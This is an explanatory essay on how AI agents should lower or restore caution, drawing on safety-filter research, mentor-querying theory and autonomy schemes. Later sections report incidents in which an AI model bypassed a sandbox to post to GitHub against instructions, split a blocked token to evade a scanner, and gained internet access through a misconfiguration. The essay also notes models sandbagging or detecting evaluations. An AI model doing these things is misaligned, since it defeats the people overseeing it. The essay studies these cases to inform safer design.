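A filter of this kind depends on the world model's predictions, which can be badly wrong in situations the recordings did not cover. In one simulation, a car had to avoid two areas, one of which was missing from the training data. When the model predicted a drive into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe position. The researchers therefore had the filter treat strong disagreement between models as a failure, like a collision.

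The filter also needs a threshold above which disagreement is too strong. Seo and colleagues set it using recordings they had kept out of training, choosing the value that most of these familiar recordings stayed below most of the time. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar one.

The filters were tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

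| What the filter treated as failure | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Anything unlike the successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and strong disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and any strong uncertainty, including noise | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third compared with the filter based only on recorded failures, and raised the intervention rate from 7% to about 38%. The last row shows why it helps to leave noise out. The filter that included noise prevented slightly more failures, but the arm often did nothing useful, because more experience doesn't reduce uncertainty that comes from noise. The third row shows that examples of success alone were much less useful than examples of both success and failure.

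Disagreement can also stay low when all the models are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement hardly changed there, because the models had learned from the same data and made the same mistake. The car hit an obstacle with every earlier filter they compared, including Seo and colleagues'.

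While the robot is running, their own filter compares the situation the world model predicted at each step with the one the sensors measure. It uses the errors so far to set a margin around the next prediction, then evaluates the planned action against the worst situation within that margin. Larger errors widen the margin, so the filter intervenes earlier. At the start, when the filter has made few comparisons, the margin is as wide as the designers allow.

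The margin widens faster than it narrows. The researchers aimed for a margin that would contain about 80% of errors. With their settings, an error outside the margin raises the next margin's target coverage by four percentage points, while an error inside it lowers the target by one. One surprise cancels the effect of four unsurprising steps. The Pearce and Hall rule also restores readiness after a surprise, but in that rule the surprise is the harm itself, while in this filter it is any mistaken prediction.

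Cao and Bansal tested the four filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded attempts, both good and bad, in 480 runs in total. All the filters rescued many failing attempts under ordinary conditions, but when the camera images were ten steps out of date, the best earlier filter rescued half as many as theirs. In simulation, a filter based on disagreement had fewer failures than theirs when the world model was wrong, but it often stalled the robot. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

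### Accurate predictions and rare harm

None of these signals reveals a rare hazard in a situation the agent knows well. Suppose a delivery robot drives over a loose paving stone that tips it over once in 1,000 crossings, and it has crossed 300 times without trouble. A visit-count bonus that started at 1 is now 0.06. The world model correctly predicts a smooth crossing, so the prediction error is close to zero and Cao and Bansal's margin is narrow. Several models trained on these crossings would agree, because all the crossings were smooth.

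Training each model on a different random sample of the crossings would not help, because all 300 crossings were smooth. Those crossings are only weak evidence against a hazard this rare. The signals measure how well the models predict what usually happens, and a model that ignores the stone is right 999 times in 1,000.

An agent therefore needs some information about harm that does not come from its own uneventful runs. Designers can supply examples of failure, as Seo and colleagues did, but the world model also has to preserve what distinguishes them from safe situations. World models compress camera images into a short list of numbers, and two scenes that look nearly alike may end up with the same numbers. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe situation and an unsafe one can share a representation, in which case the safety filter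 treats them identically. In the paper's navigation tests, the filter refused the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals when the filter had its own encoder, trained only to tell safe from unsafe.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar cases

An agent can also learn about harm by asking someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this mathematically. At each step, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never sees these chances. The researchers point out that in real life, people usually see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

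The goal was an agent that would be nearly as safe as its mentor and would need the mentor less and less. As the number of steps *T* grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help should approach zero, and so should its regret, the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's.

No method can avoid catastrophe in general if the agent asks its mentor for help in a share of cases that approaches zero. In the worst case, regret then approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

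The proof uses a line divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in another. Suppose an agent takes a million steps spread evenly across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so wrong actions can look safe for a very long time, but the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is only about 1 in 77,000.

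Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, called local generalisation, is that similar situations call for similar actions. If the mentor braked when an obstacle was 10 metres away, braking at 10.1 metres should be nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do there. The safety lost by copying the mentor's action from another situation is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. The example with sections meets this assumption, so the assumption is not enough by itself.

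The second assumption is that the mentor's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. For example, if a mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, a few well-chosen answers show roughly where the cut-off is. In the line with sections, by contrast, any combination of 10,000 safe actions is possible, so the agent can learn them only one at a time. For some classes, the proof also needs situations to vary somewhat at random, so that an opponent cannot choose each one exactly.

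Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents whose actions change what situations they meet later. Without help, such an agent may face two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, with nothing to tell them apart. Their method works as follows:

- The agent predicts what the mentor would do in the current situation, based on earlier answers.
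- It finds the nearest case on its list of recorded answers in which the mentor chose that same action.
- If that case is farther away than a set distance, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and adds the case to the list.
- Otherwise, it takes the predicted action, and now and then it asks anyway, at random, to improve its predictions.

The agent can ask its mentor less often over time because each answer also covers nearby situations. Suppose two numbers describe each situation, and the agent plans for a million steps. The method then lets each answer cover situations up to 0.01 away, so about 10,000 answers are enough to cover a square with sides of length 1. The method also asks roughly 100,000 random questions, which keep the number of wrong predictions low. Each wrong prediction adds little risk, because the mentor has approved the same action in a situation no more than 0.01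 away.

When *n* numbers describe each situation, both the number of questions and the total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor grow no faster than about *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps with a question approaches zero, but this can take an extremely long time when *n* is large. The table leaves out constant factors, which the proof does not specify.

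| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions as a share of one million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

A camera image has far more than 100 dimensions, though a good encoding may need fewer. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

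Even so, the method defines familiarity in a useful way. The novelty filter treated a corridor as familiar once the robot had driven through it, but this agent treats a case as familiar only once the mentor has answered it or one close to it. Steps that pass without harm don't change how often the agent asks, so the delivery robot's 300 smooth crossings would have no effect, while one answer from a mentor who knew about the loose stone would settle what to do there.

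The guarantee is only as good as the mentor, because it compares the agent with the mentor and not with the safest possible behaviour. A mentor who had crossed the stone 300 times and stopped worrying would teach the agent to cross it, and one who approved requests without reading them would make dangerous cases familiar to the agent. The mentor's policy is also fixed in the model, so the agent keeps relying on old answers even if a hazard has since appeared.

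The agent must also measure the distances between situations correctly. Plaut and colleagues liken this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Their example is two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an encoding that treated size as a simple length would place a safe case next to a dangerous one. A world model that gives safe and unsafe situations the same representation makes a more extreme error, because it sets the distance between them to zero.

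### Slower learning after long training

Artificial agents can also become slower to learn from harm, as animals do through latent inhibition. An agent that estimates a quantity by averaging all its experience gives its *n*th observation a weight of 1/*n*. This weight is its learning rate, and it shrinks with every observation.

Suppose an agent has had 1,000 harmless encounters with a machine, which then develops a fault and strikes every time. An agent that averages all its encounters needs another 1,000 before its estimated strike rate reaches 50%. An agent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 needs seven. But the fixed rate also makes the agent forget rare dangers quickly. If the machine strikes only once in 1,000 encounters, one strike raises the second agent's estimate to about 10%, and after 44 harmless encounters the estimate is below the true rate. Designers who expect a stable world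 usually let the learning rate shrink, while those who expect change keep it from falling too far.

Researchers have connected shrinking learning rates with latent inhibition, and Dayan, Kakade and Montague's Bayesian account of conditioning uses essentially the same arithmetic. The closest match to latent inhibition in machines is an agent that keeps a separate count, and so a separate learning rate, for each situation and action. That rate is a simple form of associability, and uneventful visits lower it as much as eventful ones.

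Most large neural networks work differently. Their designers often lower one learning rate for the whole network on a fixed schedule, which slows learning about familiar and unfamiliar things alike. Some training methods adjust the rate for each connection, but they lower it according to the size of past corrections. An uneventful exposure that the network predicts correctly needs almost no correction, so it barely lowers the rate. Such exposure would not produce latent inhibition through the learning rate, although it can still make the network more certain that nothing will happen.

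Long training can also make a network worse at learning even when its learning rate stays the same, an effect called loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two new kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Many of the network's units had stopped responding usefully to new input. Resetting a few little-used units throughout training largely prevented the decline.

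Loss of plasticity in a neural network is only analogous to latent inhibition. Latent inhibition is specific to the familiar stimulus and often to the place, but a network that has lost plasticity learns poorly about new things in general, including hazards it has never encountered. To recover, the network needs changes to its units or weights, not just a change of surroundings.

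## Rules for lowering an agent's caution

An agent that keeps checking every action uses most of its effort on harmless ones, but if it relaxes whenever nothing goes wrong, it will also relax around rare hazards. A designer can decide in advance how much evidence the agent needs before it drops a check. The simplest rule is to compare the effort a check takes with the loss it is likely to prevent.

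### When to drop a check

Suppose one check counts as a loss of 1 unit. If the agent skips it, the expected loss on that action is the probability that the hazard is real, times the strike rate, times the loss from one strike. The agent should check while this product is above 1 and stop once it falls below 1. The strike rate and the loss from a strike stay fixed, but the probability that the hazard is real falls with each exposure without a strike, according to the mixture formula for things that are either hazardous or harmless.

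Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that the hazard is real. A real hazard strikes on 1% of exposures, and each strike loses the agent 10,000 units. A check uses 1 unit and always reveals and prevents a strike. Skipping the first check would then lose 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10 units on average, ten times what the check uses. After 239 safe exposures, the probability has fallen to 1% and the expected loss from skipping a check to 1 unit, so the agent can stop checking.

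If the hazard is instead ten times rarer and a hundred times worse, with a strike rate of 0.1% and a loss of 1,000,000, skipping the first check loses 100 units on average. The agent can stop checking only when the probability that the hazard is present falls to 0.1%, and each quiet exposure is weaker evidence of safety than it was for the more common hazard. Checking should last about 4,700 exposures.

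For a starting probability *q*, a strike rate *h* and a loss *L*, the number of safe exposures needed is approximately

ln((*hL* − 1) × *q*/(1 − *q*)) / *h*

The loss appears only inside the logarithm, so at a 1% strike rate a loss ten times larger adds only about 230 checks. The starting probability has a similarly small effect. With a loss of 10,000, an agent that began at 50% would check for 458 exposures instead of 239, though one that began at 1% would hardly need to check at all.

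Over 10,000 actions in the first example, an agent that always checks pays 10,000 units. One that follows the rule pays about 1,300 on average, counting both checks and strikes. One that checks nothing until the first strike pays about 2,000. (Each agent keeps checking once it knows the hazard is real.)

The rule looks only one action ahead. That is enough if the agent would notice harm whether or not it had checked, because it then loses no information by skipping a check. If harm can go unnoticed without a check, checking also gives the agent information, so it should keep checking for longer.

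### How the answer depends on the strike rate

The table shows how many safe exposures the rule requires at different strike rates, given a 10% initial probability that the hazard is real.

| Strike rate if hazardous | Loss of 10,000 | Loss of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 89 |
| 1% | 239 | 698 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4,708 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 23,978 |
| 0.001% | 0 | 1 |

The agent needs more safe exposures to rule out a rarer hazard, so the number required before it stops checking rises. That number falls to zero once the hazard is so rare that, even at the start, the expected harm from an unchecked action is no greater than the burden of a check.

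A designer cannot tell from a run of safe exposures which row applies. Suppose a designer assumes a strike rate of 1% with a loss of 1,000,000, and drops the check after 698 safe exposures. If the true strike rate is 0.1%, a real hazard would go that long without striking about half the time. The probability that the hazard is real is then still about 5%, and the expected loss from each unchecked action is 52 units, compared with 1 unit for a check.

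A designer with no good estimate of the strike rate can use the least favourable one, the rate that requires the most safe exposures. For a loss equal to 10,000 checks, this rate is about one in 380 and requires 393 safe exposures. For a loss equal to 1,000,000 checks, it is about one in 38,000 and requires about 39,300. That many exposures are enough for any strike rate, or any mix of rates the designer thinks possible. If the starting probability is 10%, the number of exposures is always about 4% of the loss. The designer doesn't have to assume a strike rate, but for the larger loss the agent would keep checking more than eight times as long as it would with a known rate of 0.1%.

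### Which exposures to count

Estimating risk from a count of safe exposures assumes that each one was a fair test of the hazard, so the agent should count only those in which harm could have happened and someone would have noticed it. For example, a coding agent that edits a scratch copy cannot delete the live database, so its runs there without incident provide no evidence about what it would do with access.

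People often do not look for harm, either. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, analysed 45 working sessions with a coding agent, recorded between April and October 2026. They estimated that 23.4% of the agent's code-editing episodes ended without any independent check after the last edit (plausible range 17% to 36%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the mark.

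The sessions came from one developer, and the analysis could not detect tests that the developer ran by hand outside the agent. The unverified share also depended on what the researchers counted as a check. Before a correction for errors, it was 42.1% under their first set of rules and 25.1% under their fourth, because the agent usually checked its work by running a script or opening a page and rarely ran a formal test suite. Even at the lower figure, a record that counted every quiet episode would include many that nobody had examined.

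The agent should also keep a separate record of safe runs for each context, type of action and model version. Animals do part of this through context specificity, often regaining their wariness in a new place. A software agent with a single count of safe runs would carry the confidence it gained from renaming files over to deleting them. A new model version may behave differently in situations where the old one was safe. The old record can inform the starting probability for the new version, much as experience with similar products does, but the new version needs its own count.

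If safe exposures are counted separately for each type of action, an agent with 20 types would need 4,780 of them in the first example instead of 239. A developer who releases a new model every few months may never collect enough for the unusual types. The agent will then keep checking its unusual actions, which is reasonable because it has the least evidence about them.

Evidence of safety should expire because new hazards arrive. A hazard that arrives while the agent is not checking will eventually cause a loss, so the average loss per action is roughly the chance that a new hazard arrives during an action times the size of the loss. If the loss is 10,000 times as bad as doing one check, dropping the check is worthwhile only if a new hazard arrives less than once in 10,000 actions.

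A designer can build in the lapse by reducing the weight of earlier runs each day. If an agent makes ten counted runs a day and older runs lose 2% of their weight daily, the record levels off at the equivalent of 500 runs. The agent then reaches 239, the point at which it stops checking, on day 33 instead of day 24. If older runs lose 5% daily, the record levels off at 200, so the agent never stops checking.

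### How caution should rise again

In the worked example, an agent needs 239 quiet exposures to stop checking, but one strike is enough to make it start again because harmless things never strike. Most warnings are less clear than a strike. For example, a safeguard may block the agent's action, or a user may complain about something that turns out to be unrelated.

Suppose a warning sends the agent back to the start of its 239 checks, and that checking would usually expose a real hazard in time for someone to fix it. A false alarm wastes 239 checks, while ignoring a true one does as much harm as 10,000 wasted checks when the hazard strikes. Rechecking is worthwhile if the warning has more than about a 1 in 40 chance of being true. Caution should therefore rise faster than it falls, and on weaker evidence. A warning should also apply to a wider range of related actions than a safe record does,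 because treating a related action as dangerous adds a few checks, while treating it as safe may do much more harm.

An agent that has stopped reacting must still be able to learn from its first warning, which latent inhibition makes harder for animals. A designer can store the agent's caution level separately from the weight it gives to a harmful event, so that uneventful runs lower only the caution level. The agent should also never assign zero probability to the hazard being real, because Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

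### Sample checks, planted faults and a floor

After the agent stops checking every action, it should still check a random few. Checking 5% of actions uses only 0.05 units per action, but it detects new hazards slowly. If nobody would otherwise notice the harm, a new hazard strikes 19 times on average before a sampled check catches it. Sampling therefore suits harm that someone can repair afterwards.

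Planted faults test whether the checks still work and whether a human reviewer still reads what they approve. If a reviewer catches 29 planted faults in a row, that is fairly good evidence that they catch at least 90% of such faults, since a reviewer who caught fewer would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the reviewer must not be able to predict when they will appear.

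An agent should keep its checks on some actions however good the record is. The stopping rule treats a strike as a loss that the agent can absorb and learn from, which makes no sense if the first strike destroys something irreplaceable. With a loss of one billion units and the least favourable strike rate, the agent would need about 39 million safe exposures before dropping its checks, which would take more than 1,000 years at 100 a day.

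*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, includes reversibility among the properties that should determine how much authority an agent gets. Sending an email to an outsider or deleting a database needs stricter limits than drafting the email or flagging a database entry.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil applies a similar idea. Reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. They then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. At the middle of five levels, an agent's actions need human approval, reversibility or some other way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commit to a repository as reversible, and control commands for a chemical process as irreversible. Capability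 alone never earns an agent more autonomy, and Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the middle level or below.

### Three schemes for earned autonomy

Several groups published more detailed schemes in 2026. They differ mainly in what they accept as evidence.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, base autonomy on how often a person corrects the agent. The agent holds a separate level for each skill. It starts by observing, then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, then produces outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Their rule divides the agent's outputs into successive windows and computes the share that needed correcting in each. Above the first drafting level, promotion requires that

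- the share is lower than it was three windows earlier,
- the share is below a fixed limit,
- enough outputs score well, if a validated automatic scorer exists, and
- a person authorises the promotion.

Demotion needs no person. The system lowers the level automatically when corrections become too frequent or when inputs look too unfamiliar.

Suppose each window has 50 outputs and the reviewer corrects 10, then 7, then 5, then 2. The share corrected has fallen from 20% to 4%, so the skill qualifies under a 5% limit. A reviewer who had gradually stopped reading would produce the same numbers. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend occasional planted checks. Human authorisation offers weak protection if the inattentive reviewer is also the one who gives it.

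The conditions have two other flaws. Taken literally, the first condition would never promote a skill that needed no corrections from the start, because the number of corrections cannot fall below zero. The rule also counts a spelling mistake and a disastrous instruction as one correction each. Demotion depends on how often corrections occur, so that ordinary errors don't make the level fluctuate, but this means one severe error among 50 good outputs could leave the agent's level unchanged. A separate trigger for severe errors would fix this.

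In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes a system that ties an agent's authority to test results and other evidence. The system checks whether each piece of evidence is still valid, for example whether it has expired, and whether it applies to the agent's current conditions. A person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and the system works out how much authority the current evidence supports, up to that ceiling.

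In simulated trading, an agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 in normal market conditions. When the market moved outside the conditions the agent had been tested in, the test evidence was still valid but no longer applied, so the system cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent only propose orders for human approval. The system restored the agent's authority when normal conditions returned. Replacing the agent's model also reduced its authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme did not. The system also rejected orders it had approved under an earlier level of authority if they had not yet gone through.

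It was reasonable to restore authority at once, despite the rule that caution should fall slowly, because no harm had occurred and the old evidence applied again. After a strike, the evidence would have turned out to be wrong, and the agent should start earning its authority again.

The same evidence can also support different decisions. In another of Shajari's tests, a cautious policy removed live trading after a change in conditions, while a more tolerant one kept it with a limit of $5,000. People supply the figures for the size of the loss and the acceptable risk, as they do in the stopping rule.

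Khan and Kumar K S base an agent's autonomy on proof that its work was checked. They treat an agent's statement that it has finished a task as only a claim until an independent check runs after its last edit. Their proposal has five levels, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. To run several cooperating sessions without step-by-step approval, an agent would need proof for at least 95% of the tasks it marks complete. In their sessions, 42.2% of the tasks marked complete had that proof.

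Their prototype's main weakness is that it detects that a check ran but doesn't record whether it passed, so a failed test currently counts as proof. They list fixing this first among the improvements it needs.

| Scheme | What counts as evidence | What lowers autonomy | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Few and falling corrections by a person | Frequent corrections or unfamiliar inputs | Output quality in a small pilot, not the promotion rule |
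| Shajari | Tests and evaluations that are valid and match current conditions | A model change or untested conditions | Loss and recovery of authority in simulated trading, not gradual expansion |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Independent checks after the last edit | Worse results, for example after a model upgrade | Recording and measurement on 45 sessions, not the levels |

Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model writing the outputs and another scoring them. None of the three groups has shown that agents promoted under its scheme cause less harm than agents promoted by human judgement, or that its scheme demotes an agent before a serious failure. Shajari's scheme has the best test of withdrawal, but withdrawal works only when the system detects that conditions have changed.

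### Withdrawing and restoring access at OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case at OpenAI. The company had let some staff use, under monitoring, a model that could work alone for very long periods. When something blocked its way, the model kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up. The company's existing tests had not revealed this behavior.

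In one case, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it) and used it to post them on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a kind of password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

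OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

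This follows several of the rules above. OpenAI withdrew access quickly, restored it in part, and used evidence from tests as well as time without incidents. The evidence was still modest. The replayed situations came from the same period of use that had prompted the new safeguards, so they reveal little about new kinds of failure. OpenAI was also reporting on its own work.

One of the low-severity misses also deserves more concern than its rating. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it ran. In a record that counts only outcomes, this would be an uneventful exposure, yet it is stronger evidence of a hazard than many quiet sessions are of safety.

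The case is also relevant to two of the counting rules. In the token incident, each step could look acceptable even though the sequence was not. Someone who counted every permitted step as a safe exposure would have recorded many of them during the session in which the model evaded a control. For long-running agents, the whole session should count as one exposure. The GitHub post was harder to undo than an ordinary commit. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already copied the method into their own submissions.

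Later pauses show that such a restoration can be fragile. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on models it planned to release for two weeks. It then resumed smaller training runs and evaluations but kept the largest run on hold.

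In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the restricted environments, and that training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. Deliberate attacks like these are stronger evidence than a month without incidents, because they create opportunities for failure that rarely arise in ordinary use. However, two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring, and they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

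### Objections to relying on a record

An agent may behave well only when it expects to be checked. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated or deliberately underperformed on tests. If an agent causes harm only when it believes nobody is looking, its checked runs will show no harm, but they are no evidence that it is safe.

Audits that the agent cannot predict can restore some of the evidence. If a person examines a random 5% of unchecked actions afterwards, the agent must take about 4,780 unchecked actions for the person to examine 239. The rest go unexamined, so this approach suits only reversible actions. It also fails if the agent can tell which actions the person will examine.

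A designer can also keep the conditions that produced the agent's safe record. Sessions without incident under a monitor are evidence of how the agent behaves when monitored, so the designer can remove the human approval prompts and leave the monitor running. This gives the agent more freedom without assuming that it would behave the same way unobserved.

No feasible record of safe exposure is long enough to justify lowering caution about catastrophic harm, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for software that must almost never fail. Other evidence is needed, and testers can provide it by building situations in which a real hazard would strike far more often than in ordinary use. Suppose a hazard would cause a loss of 1,000,000 and strike in 0.1% of ordinary exposures but 10% of tests. Then 45 clean tests lower the probability that the hazard exists as far as 4,708 safe ordinary exposures would.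 This works only if the tests trigger the same hazard, and OpenAI concedes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

Designers can also reduce the loss. If backups and spending limits cut the loss from that same strike from 1,000,000 units to 1,000, an unchecked action loses 0.1 units on average at the start, and no check is necessary. Taking away an agent's access to a dangerous tool prevents harm through that tool without any inference about the agent. An agent can also ask a mentor who knows about the hazard, and one answer may be more informative than thousands of runs without incident. These measures still require judgement, since someone has to decide that the backups work and that the mentor is right, but people can inspect a backup directly, unlike a rare event that has not happened.

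Human approval is poor evidence if the reviewer has stopped reading, as some reviewers of AI-written code may have. A designer can measure the reviewer's attention by planting faults, then discount the approvals accordingly. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If review is the only way to notice a strike, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, the agent in the first example needs about 1,760 approvals to match the evidence from 239 perfect checks. The discount also gives the designer a reason to send fewer requests if the reviewer would then read them, though Yan's study suggests that fewer prompts alone will not make people careful.

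Caution has drawbacks that can undermine safety. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing that the monitored activity uses. Staff must also pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a likely serious alert is false. The stricter security requirements significantly delayed research, and moving safety research to secured environments became a priority, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed some of that work too. Users who tire of permission prompts sometimes turn them off, and an agent that avoids a harmless action never learns that the action is harmless.

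These costs are a reason to try cheaper checks before reducing their number. In the first example, an automatic check that costs 0.01 units and works as well as the original should continue for 698 safe exposures instead of 239, but the total cost falls from 239 units to 7. OpenAI made a related choice after restoring access. It made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative, then kept tuning them to interrupt people less often, and says this did not weaken them.
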